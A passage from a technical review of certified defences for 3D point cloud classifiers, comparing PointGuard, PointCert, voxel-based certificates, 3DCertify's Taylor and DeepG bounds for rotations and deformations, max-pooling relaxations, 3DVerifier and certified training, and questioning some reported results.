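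Standard completion networks learn to minimise the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point of one cloud to its nearest neighbour in the other. A completed cloud can have a low Chamfer distance and still be misclassified. Zhang and colleagues therefore added the classifier's error, multiplied by a weight λ, to the training objective. Certified accuracy rose with λ and then fell, because a large weight led to completed clouds that no longer resembled the object. They chose λ = 0.0005.

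This training needs the classifier's gradients. A customer who can only send queries can train a student model to imitate the classifier's outputs and use the student's gradients instead. This gave similar certified accuracy. Starting from a completion network already trained on other 3D models helped, as did having more labelled clouds.

### Comparing PointGuard and PointCert

On ModelNet40, PointCert certified 79% of the test clouds against 50 perturbed points, while PointGuard and Gaussian smoothing certified 0%. The clouds had 10,000 points, and PointCert used m = 400 with a PointNet trained on sub-clouds. Any mix of 50 additions, deletions and replacements can affect at most 100 sub-clouds, so the correct label led by at least 200 votes for the certified clouds. The same lead certifies them against 100 added or deleted points.

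To make the comparison fair, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the other two methods until all three had similar certified accuracy without an attack. They used a noise level of σ = 0.25 for Gaussian smoothing, whose certificate limits the total movement of the points rather than the number of edits, and k = 256 for PointGuard. The choice of k determines the result at 50 points. The table below shows the most edits each method could certify on a cloud of 10,000 points if every vote agreed. The PointGuard values are calculated with 10,000 subsets, α = 0.0001 and 40 classes.

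| Method | Points per vote | Added | Deleted | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard, k = 256 | 256 | 26 | 227 | 26 |
| PointGuard, k = 128 | 128 | 53 | 452 | 53 |
| PointGuard, k = 64 | 64 | 108 | 886 | 106 |
| PointGuard, k = 32 | 32 | 218 | 1,696 | 213 |
| PointCert, m = 200 | about 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| PointCert, m = 400 | about 25 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| PointCert, m = 800 | about 12 | 400 | 400 | 200 |

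With k = 256, PointGuard cannot certify more than 26 replaced points for any cloud, so its certified accuracy at 50 replaced points must be zero. With k = 32, its limits are higher than those of PointCert with m = 400.

When both methods use parts of the same size, PointGuard certifies more changes than PointCert from the same votes. In the earlier example, where 75% of the parts vote "chair" and 15% vote "table", PointCert certifies 120 additions or 60 replacements. With the same vote shares, k = 25 and 10,000 subsets, PointGuard would certify about 180 additions or 130 replacements, even after allowing for sampling error. PointCert certifies fewer because, in its worst case, every affected sub-cloud changes its vote from "chair" to "table", which reduces the lead by two votes. In PointGuard, a deletion only removes subsets and an addition only creates new ones.

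When Zhang and colleagues tried smaller values of k, PointGuard tolerated more edits, but its certified accuracy without an attack was much lower than PointCert's. They attribute the lower accuracy to PointGuard having to estimate its bounds from samples. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because with 10,000 subsets estimation reduces the lead by at most about 0.05, which should matter only when the vote is nearly tied. Liu and colleagues also reached 69.7% certified accuracy at 30 replacements with subsets of only 16 points.

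Training may account for part of the gap, since PointCert's base classifier learns from up to 400 labelled sub-clouds per object, while PointGuard's training procedure draws one subset of each object in a batch. A test with parts of equal size and equally well-trained base classifiers would show how much of the gap remains. The 79% is good evidence that PointCert works, but without such a test, the 0% is weak evidence of how good PointGuard could be.

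PointCert's deterministic guarantee is an advantage, though perhaps a smaller one than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues object that an error probability of 0.001 is too high for a system that classifies point clouds constantly. But reducing α weakens a probabilistic guarantee only slightly. If all 10,000 votes agree, reducing α from 0.0001 to one in a billion lowers the provable share of the winner only from 0.9987 to 0.9976.

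Fixing PointGuard's random seed would also make it deterministic, but Zhang and colleagues found that its certified accuracy was then low. Once the draws are fixed, a single added point could in the worst case affect every subset, and a deterministic proof must cover that case.

PointCert needs less computation than PointGuard. It passes each of the 10,000 points through the base classifier once and takes less than 0.51 seconds per cloud. PointGuard, with 10,000 subsets of 256 points each, processes 2.56 million points.

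Zhang and colleagues also attacked all the defences directly, adapting existing attacks to the voting. For example, they chose each added point so that it raised the average error over many sub-clouds. PointCert was more accurate than the other methods except when the attacker deleted thousands of points. PointGuard did better there because it still draws k points from whatever remains, while PointCert's sub-clouds shrink with the cloud. If an attacker deletes 8,000 of 10,000 points, a sub-cloud has about five points left. PointCert's certificate covers far fewer deletions than this, but a sensor with a blocked view could lose that many points without any attacker.

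### Clusters of added points

PointGuard and PointCert both measure an attack by the number of points edited, so neither can certify much against an attacker who adds a dense cluster, such as a small ball next to the object. If the attacker adds a ball of 200 points to a cloud of 1,024, about 94% of PointGuard's 16-point subsets contain at least one point of the ball. PointCert spreads the ball's points over many sub-clouds, even though those points lie close together.

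In *Provable Defense Against Clustering Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, Denipitiyage, Ajanthan and colleagues count affected regions instead of individual points. They divide space into small cubes called voxels, draw k of the voxels that contain points, and classify all the points inside them. The certificate therefore depends on how many voxels a cluster touches, regardless of how many points it contains. The proof uses the same kind of counting as PointGuard's, with voxels in place of points. If V voxels contain points and the attack touches A of them, the winning class's lead must be at least 2(1 − C(V − A, k)/C(V, k)) for the certificate to hold.

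A cluster of points narrower than one voxel can still touch eight voxels if it sits at a corner where they meet. If the cloud occupies 300 voxels and the vote uses k = 16, certifying against changes to eight voxels requires a lead of about 0.72. Three such clusters could touch 24 voxels, and then even a unanimous vote would not be enough to certify the prediction.

Denipitiyage and colleagues report only accuracy under attack, so their experiments don't show how often the certificate succeeds. They also tested a simplified version that randomly samples the possible draws and limits the number of points per voxel. When the attacker added a ball to ModelNet40 objects, accuracy stayed at 75% as the ball grew towards 500 points, compared with 45% for PointGuard. They used an undefended PointNet to generate the attacks, so an attack aimed at the vote itself might do more damage.

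### Small movements and later work

Neither certificate holds if every point moves, even slightly. Each point's new coordinates give it a new hash, so nearly all points land in different sub-clouds. The new sub-clouds are about as good a random division as the old ones, so the label will often stay the same, but the proof has to assume that every vote could change. PointGuard has the same problem because every subset now consists of moved points.

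PointCert hashes the coordinates as text, so even saving them with fewer decimals changes what it hashes. Keeping the number format the same ensures that the same cloud always gives the same sub-clouds.

A brief search found little newer work on certified voting against point edits. Li and colleagues (2026) still cite PointGuard as their example of a certified defence. *KNN-Defense* (Jamali, Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues, 2025) addresses dropped, shifted and added points with a nearest-neighbour search instead of a certified vote.

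FreqCert, the only later voting certificate to emerge, covers small movements of points but not additions, deletions or replacements. In *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025) group points by their role in the overall shape, which they calculate from a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours. They reason that a small movement should rarely send a point to another group, and they conclude in their theorems that the groups' votes stay the same.

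That step is doubtful. In PointCert, an unaffected sub-cloud contains exactly the same points as before, so its label cannot change. In FreqCert, a group can keep all its members even though every one of them has moved. The theorems do not limit how the base classifier's output changes when points move, so a group with the same members could still vote differently.

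## Enclosing every rotated, twisted or tapered copy of an object

Rotating an object moves nearly all of its points, so the voting certificates don't cover even a small turn. But when the axis is known, the angle alone determines where every point goes. Lorenz and colleagues used this to build a verifier called 3DCertify. It first computes upper and lower bounds on every coordinate of every point, each a linear function of the transformation's parameters. It then passes these bounds through the network, including max pooling, using an existing bound propagation verifier (DeepPoly in most of the experiments).

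### Bounds that depend on the angle

Suppose a cloud contains the points (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). Rotating the cloud by θ about the z-axis changes their y-coordinates to sin θ and −sin θ, which always sum to zero. If θ ranges from −1° to 1°, each y-coordinate lies between −0.0175 and 0.0175. A verifier that receives only these two intervals has to allow for a sum anywhere between −0.035 and 0.035. In a cloud of 64 points, the rotation changes up to 128 coordinates, and intervals let all of them vary independently.

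Linear bounds keep the connection between the two coordinates by expressing both in terms of θ. With θ in radians, sin θ stays within 0.000003 of θ over this range, so the coordinates are almost exactly θ and −θ. When the network adds them, θ cancels, and the sum is within 0.000006 of zero.

### The Taylor method

Let f(θ) be one coordinate of a point after the transformation, and let t be the midpoint of the range of θ. If f is twice continuously differentiable, then

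f(θ) = f(t) + f′(t)(θ − t) + ½f″(ξ)(θ − t)²

for some ξ between t and θ. The first two terms form a straight line, and the last term, the remainder, is the error of that line. Nobody knows ξ, but it lies in the same range as θ. The method therefore bounds the remainder by interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a formula by the range it can take and works out the range of the result. The line plus the remainder's largest value is the upper bound, and the line plus its smallest value is the lower bound.

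Lorenz and colleagues illustrate this with the point (1, 1, 1), rotated about the z-axis by an angle θ of up to 90° in either direction. Its new x-coordinate is cos θ − sin θ. Expanding around the midpoint, t = 0, gives the line 1 − θ and the remainder ½(sin ξ − cos ξ)θ². Over this range, sin ξ lies in [−1, 1] and cos ξ in [0, 1], so sin ξ − cos ξ lies in [−2, 1]. Since θ² lies in [0, 2.47], the remainder lies in [−2.47, 1.23].

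These bounds are too loose to be useful. They are 3.70 apart at every angle, although the coordinate only varies between −1 and 1.41. The true remainder lies between −1.57 and 0, but interval arithmetic overestimates this range because it treats sin ξ, cos ξ and θ as if they could vary independently.

Over ±1° the same calculation gives tight bounds. The bracket is close to −1 and θ² is at most 0.0003, so the remainder lies in about [−0.00016, 0]. The table compares the linear bounds with a plain interval for the same coordinate, also computed by interval arithmetic.

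| Range of θ | Gap between the linear bounds | Width of the plain interval |
|---|---|---|
| ±90° | 3.70 | 3.00 |
| ±60° | 1.22 | 2.23 |
| ±30° | 0.21 | 1.13 |
| ±10° | 0.018 | 0.36 |
| ±1° | 0.00016 | 0.035 |

Reducing the range from ±10° to ±1° makes the interval about ten times narrower, but the gap between the linear bounds becomes more than a hundred times smaller because the remainder depends on the square of the range. An implementation has to treat θ² as never negative. Multiplying the interval for θ by itself would allow negative values and double the gap at ±1°.

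With several parameters, the remainder is half the sum, over all i and j, of the second derivative with respect to θᵢ and θⱼ times (θᵢ − tᵢ)(θⱼ − tⱼ). Three angles give nine terms instead of one, so the remainder can be about nine times as large for pieces of the same width. The chain rule gives the derivatives of a composition, such as a taper followed by a rotation, and the method encloses the whole composition at once.

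Some transformations are easier to bound than rotation. A shear is linear in its two parameters, so its remainder is zero and the bounds are exact. A taper is nonlinear in only one of its two parameters. The remainder of a twist contains the square of the point's height z, so it is small near the middle of the object.

The paper's appendix contains errors in these formulas, so it is safer to derive them again before coding them. One entry of the linear term for twisting contains θ where it should contain the midpoint t, and the printed derivative of a z-rotation with respect to its angle has z as its third entry, which should be 0.

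### Splitting the range

Sixty separate certificates, each for a piece 2° wide, together cover all angles from −60° to 60°, provided the pieces leave no gaps. Each run of the verifier covers every angle in its piece, whereas testing 60 individual angles would leave the angles between them unchecked.

With more than one parameter, the pieces have to cover every combination. These are the numbers of runs per object with pieces of 2° along each axis:

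| Range per axis | One axis | Two axes | Three axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5° | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| ±10° | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| ±60° | 60 | 3,600 | 216,000 |

Lorenz and colleagues report average verification times of 56 to 119 seconds per object for clouds of 64 points and a rotation range of ±3°, depending on a setting of the max pooling step. At 56 seconds per run, covering ±60° takes 56 minutes for one axis, 56 hours for two and 140 days for three. The runs are independent and can run on several machines at once, but that helps little because the total time grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

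A verifier could start with wide pieces of the range and split only those that fail, which would save runs wherever the network's prediction is clear. An attack is also worth trying first, since a single rotation that changes the label rules out a certificate for the whole range.

### DeepG for point clouds

3DCertify can also compute its linear bounds by a slower method, DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed for images. DeepG finds a lower bound in three steps:

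1. Sample some parameter values and compute the transformed value at each. Then use linear programming to find the line that lies on or below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
2. Bound how far this line can rise above the true curve between the samples. DeepG does this with a Lipschitz constant, the most that the difference between line and curve can change per unit of the parameter, and it keeps cutting the range into smaller parts until the bound is accurate to a chosen tolerance.
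3. Lower the line by that amount.

In Balunović and colleagues' example, the curve is the brightness of one pixel as an image rotates by an angle φ between 0 and 45°. Five samples produce the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, with φ in radians. This line isn't a valid lower bound, because at φ = 0 it exceeds 1, the maximum pixel brightness. The second step finds a violation of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, and the third lowers the line to 0.97 − 0.90φ. An upper bound works the same way. Balunović and colleagues proved that the lines approach the best possible ones as the number of samples grows and the tolerance shrinks.

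For narrow pieces, the Taylor bounds are almost as tight as the best pair of lines. For the x-coordinate of (1, 1, 1) over ±1°, the average gap is 0.000155 for the Taylor bounds and 0.000152 for the best pair. Over ±30° the difference is larger, with average gaps of 0.21 for the Taylor bounds and 0.13 for the best pair.

The Taylor method is faster than DeepG because it evaluates a fixed formula, while DeepG solves an optimisation problem for every coordinate. For a composition of twisting, tapering and rotating, Lorenz and colleagues measured 65 milliseconds for the Taylor method and 65,447 for DeepG, a factor of about 1,000. For a cloud of 300,000 points and one rotation angle, the Taylor method took 0.1 seconds on one processor thread, while DeepG took 25 minutes on 16 threads.

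Only the first stage is fast enough for the real-time certification that Lorenz and colleagues suggest this speed could allow. If the second stage takes about a minute, replacing DeepG with the Taylor method roughly halves the total time for the three-part composition but hardly changes it for a simple rotation, where DeepG needs less than half a second. A verifier may still be unable to carry 300,000 enclosed points through a network. According to *3DeformRS* (2022), which certifies the same kinds of transformations by random sampling, 3DCertify loses much of its ability to certify as clouds get larger.

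The Taylor method does not transfer directly to images. Each pixel in a rotated image takes its brightness from a weighted average of neighbouring pixels in the original. The graph of brightness against rotation angle has a kink wherever the set of neighbours changes, so it isn't twice differentiable there. Point clouds avoid this problem because their points move without being resampled onto a grid.

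Research on images has therefore continued to build on DeepG. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces each straight bound with a piecewise linear one, which can follow the curve more closely. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replace DeepG's iterative steps with formulas that suit a graphics processor. They report speed-ups of up to 526 times, so much of DeepG's slowness may come from its implementation. They also call splitting a very effective way to gain precision, which makes a fast enclosure valuable even when a slower one is slightly tighter.

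### Results for rotation

Lorenz and colleagues tested a PointNet without its two alignment networks, using clouds of 64 points from ModelNet40. They drew 100 test objects at random and reported the share of correctly classified objects that they could certify. Their percentages imply that the network classified 92 of the 100 correctly. For all rotations, they split the range of angles into 2° pieces along each axis.

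| Axes | Range per axis | Runs per object | Plain intervals | Refined intervals | DeepG | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (z) | ±20° | 20 | 70.7% | 84.8% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| One (z) | ±60° | 60 | 54.3% | 80.4% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Two | ±5° | 25 | 6.5% | 10.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Two | ±10° | 100 | 3.3% | 4.3% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| Three | ±2° | 8 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 72.8% | 69.6% |
| Three | ±5° | 125 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

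The 95.7% at ±60° corresponds to 88 objects. Dividing by all 100 test objects would give 88%, and with so small a sample, the figure for the full test set could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98% of the correctly classified objects. (The paper's running text mentions ±5° for two axes and ±3° for three, but its results go up to ±10° and ±5°.)

The refined intervals adapt a method from *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019), with 15,625 splits. Finer splitting helps because interval arithmetic can greatly overestimate how far a point moves. For example, when the point (1, 1, 1) has turned by −45°, its x-coordinate, cos θ − sin θ, is at its maximum, and another degree either way changes it by only 0.0002. Interval arithmetic gives a width of 0.049 for the same range of angles. Refinement removes this error, but it still produces a separate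 interval for each coordinate and doesn't record that the coordinates depend on the same angle. This omission matters much more with several axes, where even the refined intervals certify almost nothing.

Balunović and colleagues found the same pattern with images. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, for shifts of up to two pixels both horizontally and vertically, intervals certified 0% of the images and DeepG certified 77%. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, linear bounds for each arithmetic operation inside the transformation certified 14%, while DeepG's bounds for the whole transformation certified 90%. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) likewise describes bounds propagated through image transformations as often loose or uninformative.

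A range of ±5° about each of three axes covers every rotation of up to 5° about any axis, as well as some larger rotations of up to about 8.8°. When the angle per axis is large, it is a poor guide to the size of the combined rotation. For example, turning an object by 180° about each of the three axes in succession returns it to where it started. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) leaves such compound rotations out of its reported statistics because their total angle does not rise steadily with the angle per axis.

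### Results for shear, taper, twist and combinations

The results below are for the same network. The times are for computing the enclosure only. In most rows, the times barely change between the smaller and the larger range, which suggests that Lorenz and colleagues used one piece for the whole range.

| Transformation | Range | DeepG, certified | DeepG, time (ms) | Taylor, certified | Taylor, time (ms) |
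|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, three axes | ±1° | 73.9% | 391 | 73.9% | 8.87 |
| | ±1.5° | 8.7% | 405 | 8.7% | 6.88 |
| Shear | ±0.02 | 93.5% | 230 | 93.5% | 0.07 |
| | ±0.03 | 70.7% | 228 | 70.7% | 0.07 |
| Taper | ±0.1 | 81.5% | 232 | 81.5% | 0.46 |
| | ±0.2 | 28.3% | 232 | 28.3% | 0.47 |
| Twist | ±10° | 76.1% | 209 | 76.1% | 0.70 |
| | ±20° | 23.9% | 211 | 23.9% | 0.64 |
| Twist and z-rotation | ±10°, ±1° | 60.9% | 580 | 57.6% | 3.04 |
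| | ±20°, ±1° | 16.3% | 515 | 7.6% | 3.21 |
| Taper and z-rotation | ±0.1, ±1° | 68.5% | 531 | 69.6% | 4.64 |
| | ±0.2, ±1° | 20.7% | 918 | 20.7% | 4.54 |
| Twist, taper and z-rotation | ±10°, ±0.1, ±1° | 20.7% | 32,216 | 20.7% | 64.08 |
| | ±20°, ±0.2, ±1° | 5.4% | 65,447 | 5.4% | 65.04 |

Lorenz and colleagues describe the Taylor method's loss of precision as minimal, and in most rows there is none. The exception is the wider twist combined with a rotation, where DeepG certified 15 objects and the Taylor method certified 7. A range of ±20° is wide enough for the Taylor remainder to matter. In one row the Taylor method certified one more object than DeepG. This can happen because the bounds with the smallest average gap aren't always the best for a particular network.

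### Why certification falls so fast

For rotation about three axes, the certified share drops from 73.9% at ±1° to 8.7% at ±1.5°. With eight pieces per object, the Taylor method earlier certified 69.6% at ±2°, a range that includes every rotation within ±1.5°. A single run at ±1.5° therefore failed to certify at least 60% of the objects even though no rotation in that range changes their label.

Most of the precision must be lost in the second stage, as the bounds pass through the network, because loose enclosures can't explain this result. DeepG's bounds produce exactly the same two percentages, and for shearing, where the enclosure has no error, the certified share still falls from 93.5% to 70.7% when the range grows by half.

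Each additional parameter makes that stage harder, because the effects of the parameters add up. If a neuron's input responds equally strongly to three angles, a piece of ±1° in all three makes that input vary as much as a piece of ±3° in one angle. More neurons can then switch between the flat and sloping parts of the ReLU, and a linear relaxation is inexact for those neurons. To vary the input no more than a 2° piece in one angle does, pieces in three angles would have to be two thirds of a degree wide. Covering ±60° in each angle would then take 180³ runs, about 5.8 million, instead of the 216,000 needed with 2° pieces.

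Part of the fall may come from training rather than the number of parameters. Preprocessing rotates each object by a random angle about the vertical (z) axis, so the network has learned to handle z-rotations but not tilts, shears, tapers or twists. A twist has only one parameter, yet its certified share is far below that of a z-rotation. Certifying rotations about the x-axis alone would help separate the two explanations, but Lorenz and colleagues don't report that experiment. Splitting would also take little computation for twists, because a range of ±20° needs only 20 pieces of 2°. The figure of 23.9% therefore probably understates what the method can certify.

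For large rotations about three axes, more computation would not help much. Zhao and colleagues' rotation-only attack fooled their PointNet on almost every object even at ±22.5° per axis. If the network that Lorenz and colleagues used is similarly fragile, nearly all of the computation at ±60°, which takes 216,000 runs per object, would go to objects that cannot be certified.

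## Carrying the bounds through a point cloud network

Verifiers built for images lose much of their precision at one layer of a PointNet, the global max pooling layer. Lorenz and colleagues used the verifier DeepPoly to measure the average gap between the upper and lower bounds after each layer, and found that the gap begins to widen significantly after pooling.

An image network typically pools only a few neighbouring values at a time, such as a 2 × 2 block, whereas PointNet takes each of its 1,024 maxima over all the points in the cloud.

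### Relaxing a maximum

Let y = max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ lies in [−1, 0.25] and x₂ in [0, 1]. Each input is a lower bound on y. DeepPoly picks the input with the highest lower limit, which gives y ≥ x₂. For the upper bound it uses the largest value that any input can reach, so y ≤ 1. This bound is correct, but it is a constant, so it does not capture how y depends on x₂.

3DCertify keeps some of that dependence. It considers the case where x₁ is the maximum and the case where x₂ is, and computes the convex hull of the two, the smallest convex region that contains both. The hull gives two sloping upper bounds:

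y ≤ 0.2 + 0.2x₁ + x₂ and y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂.

Keeping both upper bounds would slow down the calculations for later layers, so 3DCertify keeps the one with the lower maximum. Here that is y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂, which can reach only 1, while the other can reach 1.25.

The slope can tighten the bound in the next layer. Suppose another pooled feature always equals x₂, and the next layer subtracts it from y. The true difference is at most 0.25. The new bound gives 0.25 − 0.25x₂, which is also at most 0.25, while the constant bound gives 1 − x₂, which can be as high as 1.

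The time needed to compute a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify can't do it for a thousand values at once. It splits them into groups of up to ten, bounds the maximum of each group, and then bounds the maximum of those results in the same way. With groups of eight, a 64-point cloud needs nine small maxima per feature and a 1,024-point cloud needs 147. Lorenz and colleagues certified 93.5% of their 64-point clouds whether they used groups of 4, 8 or 12, although one large hull would in theory be more precise. Only the running time changed, and larger groups took more than three hours per cloud.

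The table shows the share of correctly classified objects that they certified against z-rotations of up to 3° either way, without splitting the range. They trained a separate network for each cloud size.

| Points | DeepPoly's bound | Convex hull bound |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 32 | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 64 | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| 128 | 72.2% | 81.1% |
| 256 | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| 512 | 39.3% | 49.4% |
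| 1,024 | 28.1% | 37.1% |

A third bound, from the image verifier CNN-Cert, certified less than 7% at every size. The convex hull helped most at 256 points, where it added 15.6 percentage points. On an image network for handwritten digits, which has much smaller pools, it added between 2.5 and 6.2 percentage points.

Even with the better bound, the certified share falls by more than half as the clouds grow from 64 to 1,024 points. Splitting the range would probably recover some of that loss, as it did for 64-point clouds, but each piece requires another run through a larger network.

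### A formula instead of a convex hull

Later work on image networks found good bounds without computing a hull. *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) chooses the upper and lower bounds with the smallest volume between them for each maximum. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) argues that these bounds are not optimal when a ReLU comes before the pooling, and derives a different bound called MaxLin.

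Let x be the input that can reach the highest value, let [l, u] be its range, and let v be the highest value that any other input can reach. If v is below l, then x is always the maximum and y = x. Otherwise

y ≤ v + (u − v)(x − l)/(u − l).

The proof has two cases. If some other input is the maximum, y is at most v, and the right-hand side is never below v. If x is the maximum, y equals x, and the right-hand side is a line that goes from v at x = l to u at x = u, so it is never below x. In the example above, l = 0, u = 1 and v = 0.25, which gives 0.25 + 0.75x₂ again.

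The formula needs only the two highest upper limits, however many inputs there are. On image networks, MaxLin certified radii up to 40% larger than those from 3DCertify's pooling bound and ran up to five times as fast. Xiao and colleagues also describe how to use MaxLin inside 3DCertify for PointNets.

The formula also suggests why precision falls in large clouds. Among 1,024 points, a second point can probably reach almost the same value as the first. If x ranges from 0.90 to 1.00 and v is 0.98, the bound rises only from 0.98 to 1.00, so it is nearly as flat as DeepPoly's constant. A better bound on each separate maximum may not help much then. Some verifiers bound several neurons jointly, but Xiao and colleagues report that these methods are too slow for large models.

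### Alignment networks

PointNet has two alignment networks, also called T-Nets. The first predicts a 3 × 3 matrix from the whole cloud and multiplies every point by it to bring objects into a standard pose. When an attacker moves the points, the matrix changes too, so each new coordinate is a sum of three products in which both factors are uncertain. Lorenz and colleagues left the alignment networks out because verifiers based on linear bounds could not handle them efficiently.

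Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *3DVerifier*, bound each product by two linear functions. Suppose p lies in [l₁, u₁] and q in [l₂, u₂]. Since p − l₁ and q − l₂ are never negative, their product isn't either, and multiplying it out gives a lower bound on pq. Since q − u₂ is never positive, the product of p − l₁ and q − u₂ gives an upper bound:

l₂p + l₁q − l₁l₂ ≤ pq ≤ u₂p + l₁q − l₁u₂.

For p in [0.4, 0.6] and q in [0.9, 1.1], this puts the product at p = 0.5, q = 1 between 0.49 and 0.51. The gap between the bounds is at most the product of the two ranges' widths, here 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both ranges had width 1, that limit would be 1. The bounds are therefore good only when both factors are known fairly precisely. This is hard to achieve for the matrix, because its entries are the output of a small but complete network with its own max pooling layer.

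The other difficulty is computation. A verifier of this kind usually works backwards, writing a neuron's bound in terms of the previous layer and then substituting each earlier layer's bounds until only the input coordinates remain. With an alignment network, it would have to do this for every later neuron through both the points and the network that predicts the matrix. 3DVerifier does this once, bounding the products directly in terms of the input points and storing the results. For later neurons, it substitutes back only as far as the multiplication and then uses the stored bounds. This can lose some precision, because terms may cancel when a verifier substitutes all the way back.

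### Certified radii for small shifts

3DVerifier certifies small shifts of the points under three norms. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The tool uses a binary search of up to ten steps to look for the largest radius it can certify. The table gives average certified radii for 100 objects from ModelNet40, with the CPU time per step in brackets. The networks in the table use max pooling and have no alignment network.

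| Points | Layers | Test accuracy | L∞, 3DVerifier | L∞, 3DCertify | L∞, best attack | L2, 3DVerifier | L1, 3DVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5 | 73.6% | 0.0137 (0.4 s) | 0.0079 (0.5 s) | 0.0222 | 0.0481 (1.5 s) | 0.0649 (0.9 s) |
| 64 | 9 | 81.2% | 0.0051 (8 s) | 0.0036 (51 s) | 0.0201 | 0.0209 (10 s) | 0.0288 (9 s) |
| 512 | 5 | 78.3% | 0.0108 (8 s) | 0.0070 (19 s) | 0.0243 | 0.0313 (5 s) | 0.0407 (4 s) |
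| 512 | 9 | 82.1% | 0.0048 (60 s) | did not finish | 0.0153 | 0.0159 (59 s) | 0.0196 (54 s) |
| 1,024 | 5 | 77.8% | 0.0135 (14 s) | 0.0085 (21 s) | 0.0345 | 0.0393 (19 s) | 0.0500 (18 s) |

3DCertify stopped after a few objects on the 512-point network with nine layers. In a separate test with ten objects, 3DCertify took 487 seconds per step and 3DVerifier took 58.

On these figures, 3DVerifier is both faster and more precise, but the figures may not be reliable. The upper bound that Mu and colleagues print for max pooling is wrong. When no input is always the largest, they bound the maximum from above by the input that can reach the highest value. In the earlier example this gives y ≤ x₂, which fails at x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0, where the maximum is 0.25. They may have meant the constant upper limit of that input, as in DeepPoly, which would be correct. If the program uses the printed formula,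 its certificates for max pooling are not valid proofs, so it is worth checking the code before relying on the tool.

If the program does use the constant, it is unclear why it certifies larger radii than 3DCertify, whose pooling bound is tighter. Pooling can't fully explain the difference, because 3DVerifier's radii at 64 points were also 29% to 53% larger with average pooling, which needs no relaxation.

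The L2 and L1 columns have a different problem. Mu and colleagues define the limit separately for each point. A point that may move a distance ε in any direction can change all three of its coordinates by ε/√3 at once, so the L2 radius should be at most about 1.7 times the L∞ radius. The L2 radii in the table are 2.9 to 4.1 times the L∞ radii. The formula printed for this step fits a limit on the total movement of the cloud, which would explain the numbers, so the L2 and L1 results are best read as limits on the whole cloud. On that reading, an L2 radius of 0.0159 for 512 points lets each point move by only 0.0007 if they all move equally far.

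The results for networks with an alignment network are the least reliable. With max pooling and 64 points, Mu and colleagues report these average L∞ radii:

| Layers | Test accuracy | Certified radius | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.6% | 0.554 | 0.4 s |
| 9 | 81.9% | 0.541 | 4 s |
| 13 | 86.8% | 0.122 | 24 s |

For 1,024 points and nine layers, the reported radius is 0.374 and each step takes 128 seconds. The first two radii in the table are about 40 and 100 times as large as those for the networks with 5 and 9 layers and no alignment network. If the clouds have the usual radius of 1, an attacker who can shift every coordinate by 0.55 could collapse much of the object into its centre, and no classifier should be robust to that on average. For a five-layer network with average pooling, the smallest certified radius is reported as 0.021, yet an attack succeeded at 0.01, and these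 can't both be true of the same 100 objects.

The bound on products is sound, so the error probably lies elsewhere, but these radii shouldn't be used until someone has reproduced them. Leaving out the alignment networks avoids the problem and loses little accuracy, since they added only about two percentage points in the original PointNet experiments. Mu and colleagues measured a larger benefit, with 81.3% training accuracy with an alignment network and 74.1% for a network of the same depth without one. However, Lorenz and colleagues reached 85.7% test accuracy on 64-point clouds without any alignment network. Mu and colleagues also list only one alignment network in their "full" PointNet, while the original has two.

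### Training for certification

How a network is trained affects certification far more than the choice of pooling bound. Lorenz and colleagues compared three kinds of training for L∞ shifts of 0.01. Ordinary training uses unaltered clouds. Adversarial training uses clouds altered by a quick attack. Interval-bound training passes intervals through the network, as in the crudest kind of bound propagation, and trains the network to give the right label even for the worst scores the intervals allow.

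| Pooling | Training | Accuracy, 64 points | Certified, 64 points | Accuracy, 256 points | Certified, 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Ordinary | 85.7% | 0.0% | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Max | Adversarial | 84.4% | 22.2% | 85.6% | 3.2% |
| Max | Interval-bound | 77.6% | 91.4% | 79.1% | 84.7% |
| Average | Ordinary | 81.9% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | Adversarial | 80.1% | 47.7% | 80.7% | 43.7% |
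| Average | Interval-bound | 72.7% | 85.3% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

Mu and colleagues' attacks needed an average shift of about 0.02 to fool a nine-layer network on 64-point clouds, so even a network with ordinary training may well classify many objects correctly after shifts of 0.01.

Adversarial training makes a network more robust but does little to make its robustness easier to prove, and the obstacle here is the pooling layer. Average pooling is linear, so DeepPoly represents it exactly for any number of points. Going from 64 to 256 points barely reduces the certified share with average pooling, but with max pooling the share falls from 22.2% to 3.2%.

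After interval-bound training, max pooling beats average pooling on both accuracy and certification. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to intervals being less precise for averages than for maxima. The training also works for large clouds. With 2,048 points, a max pooling network reached 77.4% accuracy, and the verifier certified 94.9% of the objects that the network classified correctly.

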